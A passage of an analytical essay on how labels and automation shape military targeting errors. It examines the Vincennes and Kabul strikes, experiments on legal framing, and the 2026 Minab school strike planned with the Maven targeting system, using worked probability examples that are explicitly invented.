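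Each record has gaps at the most important point. Fogarty's team could reconstruct the button presses of many operators, but not the console actions of Rogers, his air-warfare adviser or the tactical action officer, so the recordings don't show whether any of them called up the altitude. The team had to rely on witnesses, whose memories had been influenced by what others had shouted. One sailor reported hearing that the aircraft had dropped by 5,000 to 6,000 feet, although his own console displayed no altitudes. Crowe noted that three others supported the coordinator's account of a dive but may not have reached it independently.

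The largest gap in the evidence is that investigators study wrong labels that led to a shot, but seldom those that a crew questioned and dropped. Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003. If the system produced only those two false missile symbols, its crews caught none of the errors, but if it produced 200, they caught 99%. The published summaries do not show which figure is closer to the truth, and the same uncertainty applies to any inquiry that starts from a disaster, including one into the 2026 strike on a school in Minab. Experiments with simulated targets can count both the errors people catch and those they miss, because the experimenter knows which labels are false.

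The Sides provides a partial comparison with the Vincennes. Its crew tracked the same airliner and heard the Vincennes crew call it an F-14. The captain of the Sides judged that the aircraft was no threat because of its path relative to his ship, the limited ability of an F-14 to attack ships, the lack of radar emissions and past experience. He could reach that conclusion without rejecting the label. His ship was also in an easier position because the aircraft was not heading straight for it. Two of his sailors identified Flight 655 as a civilian flight, probably carrying pilgrims to Mecca, and recalled telling the officer in charge of the ship's weapons, who did not remember hearing them.

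## The Kabul drone strike of 2021 and experiments on labelled facts

The Patriot and Vincennes crews had only minutes to decide, but on 29 August 2021 a US strike cell, a team that directs an attack using drone video, followed one car around Kabul for about eight hours before destroying it with a missile. The cell believed the car carried a bomb, but the containers the driver had loaded into the boot held water. He was Zemari Ahmadi, an electrical engineer who worked for an American aid organisation. The missile killed Ahmadi, two other adults and seven children.

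People supplied the framing in this case. Intelligence reports had warned of an attack using a white Toyota Corolla, and US forces picked out Ahmadi's car because it stopped at an address they were already watching. The strike shows how strongly an expectation can affect reviewers without any label from a machine, which makes it a useful comparison for cases in which software supplies the verdict.

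### Eight hours of surveillance

Three days earlier, ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of Islamic State, had attacked Kabul airport during the US evacuation, killing 13 American service members and more than 100 civilians. General Kenneth McKenzie, the head of US Central Command, said in a briefing that leaders at the airport and the strike cell received more than 60 pieces of intelligence about imminent threats in the 36 hours before the strike (U.S. Central Command, 2021). Some agreed with what the drones showed and some conflicted with it. The white Corolla was one of the most frequently recurring details.

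As many as six Reaper drones were watching a compound that analysts had linked to ISIS-K when a white Corolla stopped there at 8:52 a.m. The drones followed the car for the rest of the day. The New York Times later sued for the records of Central Command's inquiry and obtained 66 partly redacted pages. In *Above the law*, Shiri Krebs (2023) used those pages to reconstruct how analysts interpreted the video. The table combines this reconstruction with McKenzie's timeline and details from Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike*.

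| Time | What the drones showed | What the cell inferred | What was happening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8:52 a.m. | Men from the car collected a bag at the compound | A link to ISIS-K, since the bag matched intelligence about the airport attack | Ahmadi was picking up his boss's laptop |
| Through the day | The car made several stops, and men got in and out | Evasive driving by members of an ISIS-K cell | Ahmadi was driving colleagues and running errands |
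| 2:00 to 3:47 p.m. | Men carefully loaded heavy items into the boot | Explosives | Ahmadi was taking water home, where the supply was erratic |
| 4:51 p.m. | The car backed into a courtyard, the gate closed and a man approached | A staging site and an accomplice | Ahmadi had come home, and the man was his cousin, a former US military contractor |

Coincidences during the day strengthened the cell's belief before the missile struck at 4:53 p.m. At about 11:20 a.m., as the men were unloading bags and jugs, US forces received intelligence that an ISIS-K leader in Kabul was dropping off supplies. Analysts also noticed a motorcycle near the car, and the original warning had mentioned one.

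Most of these observations were weak evidence. Just Security points out that the Corolla is the most common vehicle in Afghanistan and appears often in threat reports. Bayes' rule shows how weak evidence can still produce a confident mistake. Each observation multiplies the odds that a driver is a bomber by a likelihood ratio (LR), which is the probability of the act if he is a bomber divided by its probability if he is innocent:

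odds after = odds before × LR₁ × LR₂ × … × LRₙ

This form of the rule assumes that the observations are independent once we know whether the driver is a bomber or innocent. As an invented example, suppose the odds of a bomb start at 1 to 100 and the drones record five acts. If a bomber is 1.2 times as likely as an innocent driver to perform each act, the probability of a bomb rises from 1% to about 2.4%. If analysts who already suspect the driver treat each act as three times as likely for a bomber, their errors multiply and the probability rises to 71%, even though no single misreading is extreme.

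The cell also had evidence against its theory, or could have looked for it. One person told Central Command's investigators that after the strike was approved, a new report indicated that the attackers would wait until the next day. That would have meant the threat was no longer imminent, but those involved went ahead because they did not want to lose sight of the car. Krebs found no sign in the released pages that anyone had checked the licence plate or tried to identify the driver. The cell also did not know that one of the compounds Ahmadi visited was his employer's office.

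McKenzie insisted that the strike had not been rushed. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force inspector general, later reviewed the strike and thought eight hours was too short for the careful analysis needed to catch the misidentification. But the cell spent those hours watching the car, and more video of the same kind would not have revealed who was driving.

Missing the children was a separate error. In the terms of the earlier formula, the strike cell failed to recognise them, and it reported only two adult men at the scene. Trees and an overhang blocked some of the view, and one analyst who noticed more movement from the house "did not have time to react". General Said confirmed that children were visible in the footage two minutes before the launch, although he thought a viewer would have had to be looking for them. According to press reports that Just Security summarises, CIA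 analysts did recognise signs of children, but they were not sitting with the strike cell and their information did not reach the operators in time.

### The official account and its reversal

The cell also misread the explosion. The missile produced a much larger fireball than expected, and the cell reported a secondary explosion, which suggested that the car had contained explosives. Later analysts could not rule out a small amount of explosive material, but they thought the strike had most likely ignited a propane tank behind the car, creating false evidence that the strike was justified. Just Security asks whether exploding gas tanks have made other mistaken strikes seem justified.

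Central Command acknowledged possible civilian casualties about six hours after the strike, and McKenzie ordered an inquiry within a day. On 1 September, General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, still called the attack a "righteous strike". On 10 September, the New York Times published a visual investigation that retraced Ahmadi's movements and concluded that the dead were civilians (Human Rights Watch, 2021). McKenzie admitted the mistake a week later. The article did not prompt Central Command's inquiry, which is dated 9 September, but officials corrected their public account only after the newspaper had contradicted it.

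Even when he apologised, McKenzie maintained that the first compound was "very definitely associated with ISIS-K" and noted that rockets had come from there the next day. General Said was more doubtful in November. The defence publisher Janes reported that he had no reason to question the intelligence itself but thought the error was probably in linking it to a particular house and car. If he was right, the drones may have been watching the wrong compound before Ahmadi arrived.

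### The inspector general's recommendations

General Said interviewed 29 people. As Axios' *Pentagon review finds no violation of law in drone strike* (2021) reported, he attributed the deaths to "execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns" and found no violation of law. The full report was classified.

His three main recommendations for strikes under time pressure in cities were procedures to reduce confirmation bias, better information sharing during an operation, and a review of how the military checks for civilians before a strike. As part of the first, he proposed a red team, a group assigned to challenge the strike cell's assumptions.

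Someone assigned to challenge the decision could have asked what else might be in the containers, or what an innocent driver would have done differently. The assignment matters because it makes objecting part of somebody's job. The Vincennes officer who called out "possible COMAIR" had no such assignment, and the captain carried on. But a red team with the same video and intelligence might have reached the same conclusion. To do better, it would have needed other information, such as a list of aid offices, and the authority to delay a launch.

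In December 2021, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin decided that nobody would be punished for the strike. In August 2022, the Pentagon issued a plan to reduce civilian harm. According to Krebs, the Pentagon used the plan to address confirmation bias as a cause of mistaken targeting, and told military departments and intelligence organisations to review the technical training of imagery analysts. Training alone is unlikely to replace having someone else challenge analysts' conclusions, because it leaves analysts to find the faults themselves. In Skitka's experiments, training reduced commission errors but not omission errors.

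### What aerial video leaves out

Krebs, a law professor at Deakin University in Australia, thinks that confirmation bias is only part of what went wrong in Kabul. She divides the limits of aerial video into three groups:

- Technical limits concern what the equipment can record. A camera covers a certain area for a certain time, infrared images lose colour, video often comes without sound, and sensors fail.
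- Cognitive limits are biases that affect any kind of evidence. Besides anchoring and confirmation bias, Krebs includes availability bias, which means overrating whatever comes easily to mind, and representativeness bias, which means judging something by its resemblance to a familiar type.
- Human-technical limits arise when people work with the equipment. Video can draw attention away from other sources and receive too much trust, and people who rely on it may lose skill in judging a situation without it. Krebs also argues that the view from above turns individuals into interchangeable targets.

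Some experimental evidence supports the claim about attention. Krebs describes a simulation by McGuirl, Sarter and Woods in which people managing an emergency had continuous video as well as text and spoken messages. Nearly all of them missed important changes that appeared only in the messages. The Kabul case fits this pattern, since the cell ignored a late, non-visual report to keep watching the car. The argument about dehumanisation is harder to test, because investigators record what analysts concluded but seldom how they regarded the people on the screen.

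Krebs applies the same scheme to an Israeli attack in Gaza on 16 July 2014. Israeli forces had struck a suspected ammunition container in a compound in Gaza's harbour the day before, and had intelligence that Hamas operatives would gather there. At about 4 p.m., drone operators saw several figures run into the compound towards the container and identified them as Hamas operatives. The first missile killed one of them. The others fled onto the public beach, where a second missile killed three more. The dead were Ismail, Ahed and Zakaria Bakr, who were ten, and Mohammed Bakr, who was eleven. Four other children were injured.

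Israel's military prosecutors closed the case without charges, and the High Court rejected the families' petition in 2022. The attorney general's office conceded that observers on the ground could easily see that the figures were children. But it argued that the law required judging the attack from the perspective of the person who approved it, who had only the aerial video. A military expert who reviewed the footage found it "very difficult to identify that these are not adults", but a naval intelligence officer had felt sure that they were adults, because children and men run differently. In its defence, the state cited only one visual sign, that the figures had moved "swiftly".

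If the expert was right, the video gave viewers almost no basis for telling children from adults. In signal-detection terms, their sensitivity on that question was close to zero, so the intelligence and the previous day's strike determined their answer. The poorer the video was, the less we need a distorting bias to explain the mistake, because even a careful viewer would have had little except the framing to go on. However, the expert's opinion helped clear the people who made the decision, and it doesn't explain why the forces relied on this video to rule out civilians.

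They also did not use the drone to check their belief that a fence and a guarded gate kept everyone but Hamas out of the compound. After the first missile, the operators asked over the radio where the compound ended, because they worried about hitting civilians on the beach. Krebs concludes from the available records that they fired the second missile without getting an answer. The CIA analysts in Kabul had also raised a relevant doubt that did not stop the attack.

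Krebs warns that her four cases, like the shootdowns, are a selective sample, because she chose attacks in which the US or Israeli military had acknowledged an error and released enough material to study.

### The story model

Research on jurors helps explain why eight hours of observation made the Kabul cell more confident. The psychologists Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie developed the story model in the 1980s by studying mock jurors. They proposed that jurors arrange evidence into a story of goals, actions and consequences, rather than weighing each item separately and adding up the results. In this model, jurors fill gaps in the story with their knowledge of similar events, then learn which verdicts are available and choose the one that best matches the story. They are more confident if the story covers most of the evidence, is consistent, plausible and complete, and explains the evidence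 better than any other story.

In an experiment published in 1988, Pennington and Hastie gave mock jurors the same evidence from a murder case in different orders. When the prosecution's evidence followed the order of events and the defence's evidence came witness by witness, 78% of the jurors voted to convict. When the defence's evidence followed the order of events instead, 31% did. Jurors could more easily construct a side's story when its evidence was in chronological order.

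People tend to fit new evidence into a story they already have, which Krebs (2020), in *Law Wars*, calls "biased assimilation". The Kabul warning contained most of a story: an attacker, a car and a target. It lacked only a pickup of explosives, some accomplices and a final stop before the attack, and events in Ahmadi's ordinary day could be mistaken for each of these.

A rival story about a man running errands would have accounted for every observation in the table. According to the model, considering that story should have lowered the strike cell's confidence even without new facts. In a trial, the defence lawyer's job is to supply such a story, but nobody in the strike cell had that role. This suggests that a red team should build the best innocent account of the same evidence rather than only being sceptical in general. The comparison with a trial is imperfect because jurors normally hear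 the whole case before choosing a verdict, while the strike cell began with something close to a verdict.

### Legal labels and belief in the facts

Krebs directly tested whether attaching a verdict to a set of facts changes people's belief in those facts. In January 2017 she surveyed 1,983 Jewish Israelis, a sample chosen to resemble Israel's adult Jewish population. They read about an invented incident in the West Bank, presented as the summary of an official investigation. In it, a Hamas member killed an Israeli soldier with a bomb, and three other soldiers chased the attacker into a market and shot him. The soldiers also killed several bystanders, whom the investigators found to be unarmed civilians.

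Krebs randomly varied the report's source (Israel's Ministry of Defense or the United Nations Secretary-General), the number of dead bystanders (4 or 14), and the investigators' conclusion. The investigators concluded that Israel had not violated international law, that it had violated it, that it had committed war crimes, or that the evidence allowed no conclusion. Respondents read this conclusion in the introduction, before the facts, and again afterwards. They then rated how much they believed the facts on a six-point scale, which Krebs converted to a range from 0 to 100.

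| Legal conclusion | Average belief in the facts | Share who believed them |
|---|---|---|
| No violation | 58.8 | 65% |
| No conclusion | 47.2 | 49% |
| Violation | 42.3 | 44% |
| War crimes | 37.2 | 36% |

Belief fell with each harsher conclusion, although the account of events stayed the same. Compared with a report that reached no conclusion, "no violation" raised average belief by 11.6 points and "war crimes" lowered it by 10. The favourable label therefore had at least as large an effect as the term "war crimes", whose damage Krebs stresses. The war-crimes label also increased anger at the report by 22 points compared with no conclusion, but the conclusions did not affect how guilty respondents felt. The number of deaths did not affect belief.

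The name of the institution also acted as a label. When the report reached no legal conclusion, average belief was 55.7 if it came from the Ministry of Defense and 38.5 if it came from the United Nations. This 17-point gap is larger than the effect of adding "war crimes" to a report without a legal conclusion. Religious and right-wing respondents were more likely than secular and left-wing ones to reject reports that blamed the soldiers.

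In Kabul, people accepted the framing and interpreted the evidence to fit it. Many of Krebs's respondents, by contrast, seem to have rejected a label they disliked and then doubted the facts that came with it. Both reactions protect an existing belief. A label's effect can therefore depend on whether people are willing to accept it, and it doesn't always shift judgments in the direction anchoring would predict.

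The respondents were not necessarily irrational. Someone who thinks that Israeli soldiers rarely commit war crimes could reasonably infer that a commission that accused them was careless or hostile, and so trust its facts less. Krebs also could not measure accuracy, because the incident was fictional and respondents had no other evidence to examine. Her experiment shows that labels change belief, but not that they make people worse at telling true accounts from false ones.

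The study has other limits. The respondents came from one society and judged soldiers of their own country, in a conflict many already had strong views about. Only 73% thought the report was real. The respondents were also members of the public, so the results may not apply to people who establish facts for a living, such as forensic examiners. An earlier article, *The Legalization of Truth in International Fact-Finding*, also used experiments to argue that legal framing triggers biases that make disputed facts harder to settle.

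### Whether "confirmation bias" excuses institutions

A finding of confirmation bias can make the Kabul strike sound like an involuntary lapse. In the Lieber Institute's *Through the Drone Looking Glass*, Krebs warns against using psychology in this way to "explain—and excuse" military errors. Central Command's investigators even called the errors in Kabul "unavoidable given the circumstances". That is difficult to reconcile with General Said's recommendations, which make sense only if different procedures could have prevented some of the errors.

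Just Security identifies several choices behind those circumstances. The military had been in Kabul for twenty years, but the strike cell did not know the location of an American aid group's office. In 2015 an American aircrew had destroyed a hospital in Kunduz after a similar failure to use a list of protected sites. The cell had nobody trained to look specifically for children, although people had criticised drone strikes for killing children throughout those two decades. The rules reportedly required only "reasonable certainty" about the target, rather than the "near certainty" required for many other strikes.

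ISIS-K had just killed many people at the airport, and one analyst told investigators that the risk of failing to stop another attack "weighed heavily". The threat of another such attack can justify a lower standard, but commanders and policymakers set that standard, and its effect on civilians results from their decision rather than from an analyst's psychology.

The Intercept (2021) described the evidence that can support drone strikes like the one in Kabul as "often razor thin". After the Pentagon decided not to punish anyone, Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch urged Congress to ask why earlier reviews had not led to concrete change.

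The reply to the objection is that a bias excuses an institution only if the institution could not have anticipated it. Confirmation bias is well known, and an organisation that relies on people to interpret ambiguous video can expect it. According to Just Security, it is hard to imagine why the military had not introduced basic checks such as red teams long before. On this view, a diagnosis of confirmation bias makes the institution more responsible, because it had left a predictable weakness unprotected.

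Krebs accepts the psychological findings and bases institutional recommendations on them. She wants other agencies to offer alternative interpretations of drone video, decision-makers to see when analysts disagree, and training to cover the equipment's blind spots. She also wants to hold organisations rather than individuals accountable for technological failures, so that people can report their own mistakes without fear of retaliation. This could reveal more errors, but it will not satisfy critics who think somebody should answer for the ten deaths, and it will work only if the organisation faces real consequences.

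The psychological and institutional explanations can both be true of the Kabul strike. An unbiased analyst would have given the jugs and the white Corolla much less weight, but still would not have known that Ahmadi was visiting an aid office. If the office had been marked on the cell's map, even an analyst who suspected Ahmadi would have had a reason to find out who he was.

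## The Minab school strike of 2026 and the Maven targeting system

On 28 February 2026, American missiles hit a school in Minab, a town in southern Iran, killing more than 150 people, most of them children. A US analyst had identified the building as a school years earlier, but the staff who prepared the target never learned of it, just as the strike cell in Kabul did not know where the aid office was. The staff's database still listed the Minab site as military. They planned the war's strikes with the Maven Smart System, a program that uses AI to assemble and rank targets.

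The Pentagon has not published its inquiry, so most accounts of the cause come from anonymous officials, who stress different failures. By every account so far, people wrote the false label, and most accounts suggest it was once true. The dispute is over how much the software, and the speed it allowed, contributed to the label going uncorrected until the launch.

### What Maven does

Project Maven began as a Pentagon programme that used algorithms to analyse drone video and other intelligence. Google was an early partner but left in 2018 after protests about its role, and the data-analysis company Palantir took its place. As Shabibi explains in *Maven's dawn* (2026), the project produced both computer-vision algorithms, which pick out objects such as vehicles in images, and the Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence from many sources on one screen.

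*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes how Maven combines satellite images, radar, reports from human sources and other data, while language models such as Anthropic's Claude scan and summarise documents. The system can suggest targets and help planners decide how to hit them, including which munitions to use and how much fuel is required. Planners assemble a strike by clicking and dragging, in minutes rather than the hours or days it used to take. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior officials, the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets in Iran and help choose the weapons.

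US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war and more than 13,000 in 38 days, according to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (2026). Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, credited AI with cutting some tasks from hours or days to seconds.

Buildings usually reach a target list much more slowly. *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike*, republished by Reader Supported News, cites a former senior defence official who said that specialised analysts designate buildings as targets years in advance, under several layers of oversight. An entry may then go unreviewed until someone considers a strike. According to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, each target has a "basic encyclopedia" number, and military agencies and commands are responsible for keeping the intelligence behind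 it current.

Maven can therefore base a new recommendation on a much older description. A high ranking may accurately reflect the day's priorities and still depend on what an analyst wrote about the building ten years earlier.

### A label that outlived the facts

Satellite images from 2013 show the future school and a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard in a single compound. By 2016, a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), which draws on CNN's reporting. Newser, summarising other press reports, dates the walls to 2015 and a visible playground to 2017. The dates probably differ because a satellite image shows only that a wall existed by the date of the image. Images from December 2025 show people playing in the yard, according to Yuan (2026), who relayed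 CNN's findings for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua.

At least one analyst in the US military system had identified the building as a school as early as seven years before the strike, a US official told AP, but word of it had not spread sufficiently among the agencies and military staffs. Bloomberg reported in September 2026 that an analyst had spotted the changes in 2019 and logged them in a system not connected to the main intelligence database. One of CNN's sources said that a separate surveillance tool had picked up the changes. These accounts probably describe the same note.

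The label may also have been wrong from the start. Newser cites people familiar with the operation who said the database categorised the building as a factory, possibly through confusion with a nearby arms depot. If they are right, the entry contained an ordinary mistake as well as an outdated fact, and an inquiry would need to separate the two. Careful checking when analysts create an entry can prevent such a mistake, but the entry can still become outdated if the building changes later.

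How quickly a list goes bad depends on how often buildings change use. If a fraction q of listed buildings become civilian each year, the chance that a correct label is still correct after t years is

P(still correct) = (1 − q)ᵗ

Suppose q is 1%. Of 1,000 correct entries, about 96 will be wrong after ten years if nobody updates them. If q is 0.1%, about 10 will be wrong. These rates are invented, and many entries on the Iran list were less than ten years old. But even at the lower rate, a campaign that strikes 1,000 ten-year-old targets in a day would hit several sites that had become civilian, even if every analyst had done the original work properly. A planner who knows that an entry once passed several layers of oversight may trust it more, even though those checks could not detect later changes to the site.

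### The strike and the death toll

The war began on a Saturday, a school day in Iran. Staff at the Shajareh Tayyebeh school heard that bombs were falling on Tehran and began calling parents to collect their children. Many families had not arrived when the missiles hit. The times collected by Airwars (2026), a London group that tracks civilian harm, place the strike between about 11:15 and 11:30 a.m.

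Amnesty International (2026) found that the school and 12 structures in the neighbouring Guard compound all took direct hits. That pattern makes a stray missile an unlikely explanation and suggests that planners had chosen the building itself as an aiming point.

Reported death tolls range from 155 to more than 175. Iranian authorities told the New York Times soon after the attack that at least 175 people had died. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) repeated that figure, as did a letter from senators as late as July (U.S. Senate, 2026). Iranian state media settled on 168, although some reports give 168 as the number of children killed. In April, the prosecutor of Minab County lowered the official total from 168 to 156, including 120 students. Middle East Eye's *Iran revises Minab school bombing death toll to 155* (2026) gives the same breakdown but leaves out a six-month-old fetus that the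 prosecutor counted.

Airwars' count is the best documented. Its researchers identified 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children, none older than 13, and put the maximum death toll at 168. A United Nations mission also reported 157 deaths and saw grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

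### The unreleased inquiry

Within a week of the strike, the first two stages of the military's standard damage assessment pointed to US responsibility, as Cohen reported for CNN in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. By 11 March, The New York Times (2026) had reported that a preliminary military investigation reached the same conclusion and identified outdated targeting data as the likely cause. A general from outside Central Command then took over the formal inquiry and submitted findings in April.

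Central Command has kept them since. Cohen's sources said leaders never ordered the usual third stage of the damage assessment, in which analysts review all the relevant imagery and intelligence. A US official replied that the independent inquiry was meant to replace that stage and was delayed by the need to look further into failures going back years. President Trump said in July, "I don't think there can be a conclusive report." On 26 November, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, a Newsweek analysis (O'Connor, 2026), reported that the Pentagon had still not released the findings. After the Kabul strike, the Pentagon had admitted its mistake in less than a month.

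Officials gave Bloomberg the fullest description of the inquiry in September. Erfan (2026) summarises that description in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, published in a newsletter openly hostile to the Trump administration. The headline goes further than the findings, which name reliance on AI as one of several causes.

The officials pointed first to old intelligence. They also pointed to cuts of roughly 90% in the Pentagon's civilian-protection staff, which left fewer than 20 people in the whole department. Central Command's own team had shrunk from ten people to one, and no civilian-harm official reviewed the Minab site before the strike. AP reports that Wes Bryant, who used to work in the Pentagon's civilian-protection office, said the cuts had stopped the office's work on updating "no-strike lists" of schools, hospitals and other protected sites.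 Staff already knew the list was out of date when Bryant worked there.

The remaining cause was reliance on Maven under time pressure. Staff used it to build and vet target lists in minutes, work that had once taken hours. Some people at Central Command reportedly expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, but it raised no flag for Minab.

If that report is accurate, those people were close to making an omission error, like Skitka's students when their computer aid failed to announce an event. But the staff in the Minab case may have relied on a check that the software was not performing. When a tool checks entries and usually finds the bad ones, a missing flag is some evidence that an entry is sound, but it is no evidence if the tool makes no such check. A planner looking at an unflagged entry cannot tell whether the tool checked it.

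#### The warnings that commanders bypassed

CNN, however, reported that machine warnings did appear. According to Yuan, two target databases, MIDB and MARS, marked information about Iranian targets as needing an update before use. Senior commanders went ahead anyway. Two of Cohen's sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war.

Under pressure to deliver targets, analysts first updated the list's entries for missile launchers, aircraft and other mobile threats to US forces, and left many lower-priority entries unchanged. That order is defensible in military terms, since a launcher that has moved can kill someone the same day. But it left the fixed sites with the oldest descriptions, and the military still struck some of those sites.

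Both accounts can be true if the databases contained a general warning and staff were hoping for a specific one. A notice that all Iranian entries need checking gives a planner reason to distrust the list but doesn't show which entries are wrong. In signal-detection terms, it has no sensitivity because it applies equally to a missile depot and a school. The notice was still correct, and following it would have meant checking every site or postponing strikes on those that nobody had checked.

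The commanders relied too little on the databases' warnings, so their decision was not an example of automation bias. In the same operation, their staff may have trusted Maven too much when it gave no warning. Telling everyone to be more sceptical of computers would have addressed only the second problem.

### Analysts, software or pace

Albergotti's sources, who were former military officials and people familiar with the bombing, blamed human analysts. They believed officials had failed to recognise subtle changes in satellite images and had either missed public information about the school or failed to add it to the targeting database. Reuters found that even Iranian business listings included the school. The sources thought AI was unlikely to make this error because it can take in far more information than people can.

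Their account of the label's origin fits everything published since. The site would have been a "deliberate target", one that analysts selected in advance, whereas the military's AI was mostly designed to find unknown or moving targets. But the article appeared on 18 March, before the reports of bypassed warnings and of staff who expected Maven to catch old entries, so it explains less about why nobody removed the label than about how it came to be wrong.

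The claim that AI would probably have caught the change is also weaker than it sounds, because it depends on a reviewer asking for a check. Software that compares images pixel by pixel could very likely have found a new wall. Reviewers normally look over targets in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike, and they can ask for such a comparison if they notice something odd. Albergotti could not establish whether anyone did. In the formula from the first section, the software's skill affects whether somebody recognises the fault, but only once somebody has looked. A reviewer who saw nothing odd in an old description would have had no reason to request the comparison.

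Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that nothing showed its software to be at fault. The first claim is reasonable as a division of labour, since military agencies and commands maintain the target entries. But it leaves open whether the program presented those entries well. The Vincennes' computers had the correct altitude, but the large screens didn't show it. A targeting program could likewise store the date of an entry's last review without displaying it where the approving officer would see it. The published accounts do not describe what appeared on the screen for Minab.

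Critics focus more on the pace. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that the time operators have to review targets is "exceedingly small" and that mistakes will follow. Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control. The retired general David Petraeus has said he believes a person made the final decision at Minab. Even if he is right, the critics' point could still hold, because someone can approve a target without having had time to examine it.

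If the one remaining member of Central Command's civilian-harm team had tried to check 1,000 targets in the 48 hours before the war, without sleeping, they would have had less than three minutes for each. That might be enough time to notice a playground in a recent image, but not to find the image, compare it with an older one and search for the building's name.

The pace of the strikes does not fully explain the error, however. The building had been a school for roughly a decade, and for most of that time the military was not preparing 1,000 strikes in a day. An analyst found the change in 2019, but it did not reach the main database. The rush on 28 February removed the last chance to catch an error that the slower system had missed for years. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, made a similar point to O'Connor. He said that in his experience such deaths "often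 came from false assumptions that go unchallenged", and that AI that copies existing practice can speed up the same error.

#### What the inquiry would have to show

These readings overlap, so the inquiry is unlikely to find that only one is right. It could still show how much each contributed by reporting the following.

| Evidence | What it would help decide |
|---|---|
| How the site got onto the first day's list | Whether Maven recommended it or a planner took it from a prepared list |
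| What the approving staff saw, including dates and warnings | Whether the display hid the age of the entry |
| Which images and records each reviewer opened, and for how long | Whether the error was lost in looking or in recognising |
| What staff had been told about Maven's checks | Whether expecting a flag was a reasonable belief or an assumption |
| Who bypassed the database warnings, and for how many targets | How far the strike followed from a command decision |
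| How many outdated entries reviewers did remove | How well the review worked overall |

Public reports seem to conflict on how the school became a target. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg reported that Maven recommended the school site, while Albergotti's sources say people had chosen the target long before. Maven may have ranked an entry that was already in the database. In that case, a planner would have seen two apparent endorsements, one from the original analysts and one from the software, even though the software's endorsement depended entirely on the analysts'.

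Investigators could test the claim that AI would have caught the change by running the image-comparison software on the pictures available before the strike, mixed with pictures of bases that had not changed, and counting its hits and false alarms. Software that flags the school but also flags every base with a new fence would have saved little time on a list of 1,000.

### Barisha and Somalia

Computer vision played a more direct part in an earlier strike. One night in October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the village of Barisha in north-western Syria. Most US surveillance was focused on the compound. Maven's algorithms detected a vehicle about 300 metres away that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it.

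Barakat, a survivor, said the men inside were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo died, and Barakat lost an arm. The US military rejected Barakat's claim of harm and never released the results of a second review. Maven's role became public only in 2026, through Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, which Shabibi draws on.

In Minab, people created the old label and the software may have passed it on, whereas in Barisha the software started the sequence by detecting a vehicle that people might not have noticed otherwise. That detection was correct. If Barakat's account is true, the mistake was deciding that the vehicle's occupants were a threat, and it is unclear from the accounts whether the algorithm contributed to that decision. Once the detection drew attention to the vehicle, the context of the raid could have been enough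 to make it seem threatening, since anyone raiding a terrorist leader's location might expect reinforcements or an escape.

Testing whether the algorithms find vehicles would therefore have missed the problem. A commander with little time has to make a decision about every additional vehicle the algorithms find near a raid, and more sensitive detection means considering more civilians as well as more fighters.

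Two strikes cannot show whether Maven makes such errors more or less frequent. Shabibi looked for a pattern in Somalia, where US forces introduced Maven's algorithms at Baledogle airbase in December 2017. The analysis, by Airwars and The Intercept, found that civilian harm rose afterward and found no evidence that AI had made strikes safer. The Intercept published its version as *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026).

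The title refers only to the timing of the increase, which could have causes other than the algorithms. President Trump had loosened the rules for strikes in parts of Somalia in March 2017, nine months before the algorithms arrived. More strikes kill more civilians even if each one is as accurate as before, so a fair comparison needs deaths per strike. The targets may also have changed, with more strikes near towns or on people the military knew less about. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than the better-known wars, which suggests that practice there was loose for reasons unrelated to software.

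There is also no reliable way to tell which strikes the algorithms influenced. Shabibi notes that the number of Maven-assisted strikes in Iraq and Syria remains classified. If the same is true of Somalia, outsiders can compare the periods before and after December 2017, but they cannot remove most of the confounding by comparing strikes with and without Maven in the same period. The analysis is better evidence against the claim that Maven reduced harm than for the claim that it increased harm. Anyone who argues that AI has made targeting more precise should be able to show that civilian deaths per strike have fallen, and the Pentagon has the records to check.

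### AI that re-checks the targets

Palantir told Bloomberg that after the Minab strike it added a function to Maven that can "re-review underlying intelligence to identify factors that would disqualify a target". The company said the function would also flag inconsistencies and inaccuracies "that human review missed". Erfan treats the addition as an admission that the gap had contributed to the strike. That doesn't follow, since a company can sensibly add a safeguard after an accident its product did not cause. The addition does show that Palantir thought software could do part of the checking that some staff had reportedly already expected of it.

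Such a function attaches a second machine label to each target, and reviewers may come to rely on that label too. Let a be the share of bad entries that the tool flags, u the chance that people act on a correct flag, and v the chance that they still catch a bad entry after the tool has passed it. Then

share of bad entries caught = a × u + (1 − a) × v

The tool helps if this is higher than the share that people caught without it. The table works through four invented cases.

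| Case | Caught without the tool | a | u | v | Caught with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost nobody was checking before | 5% | 60% | 90% | 0% | 54% |
| People were checking well, then relax | 60% | 60% | 90% | 5% | 56% |
| The same, but the tool reads the same outdated records | 60% | 20% | 90% | 5% | 22% |
| Almost nobody was checking, and commanders override the flags | 5% | 60% | 10% | 0% | 6% |

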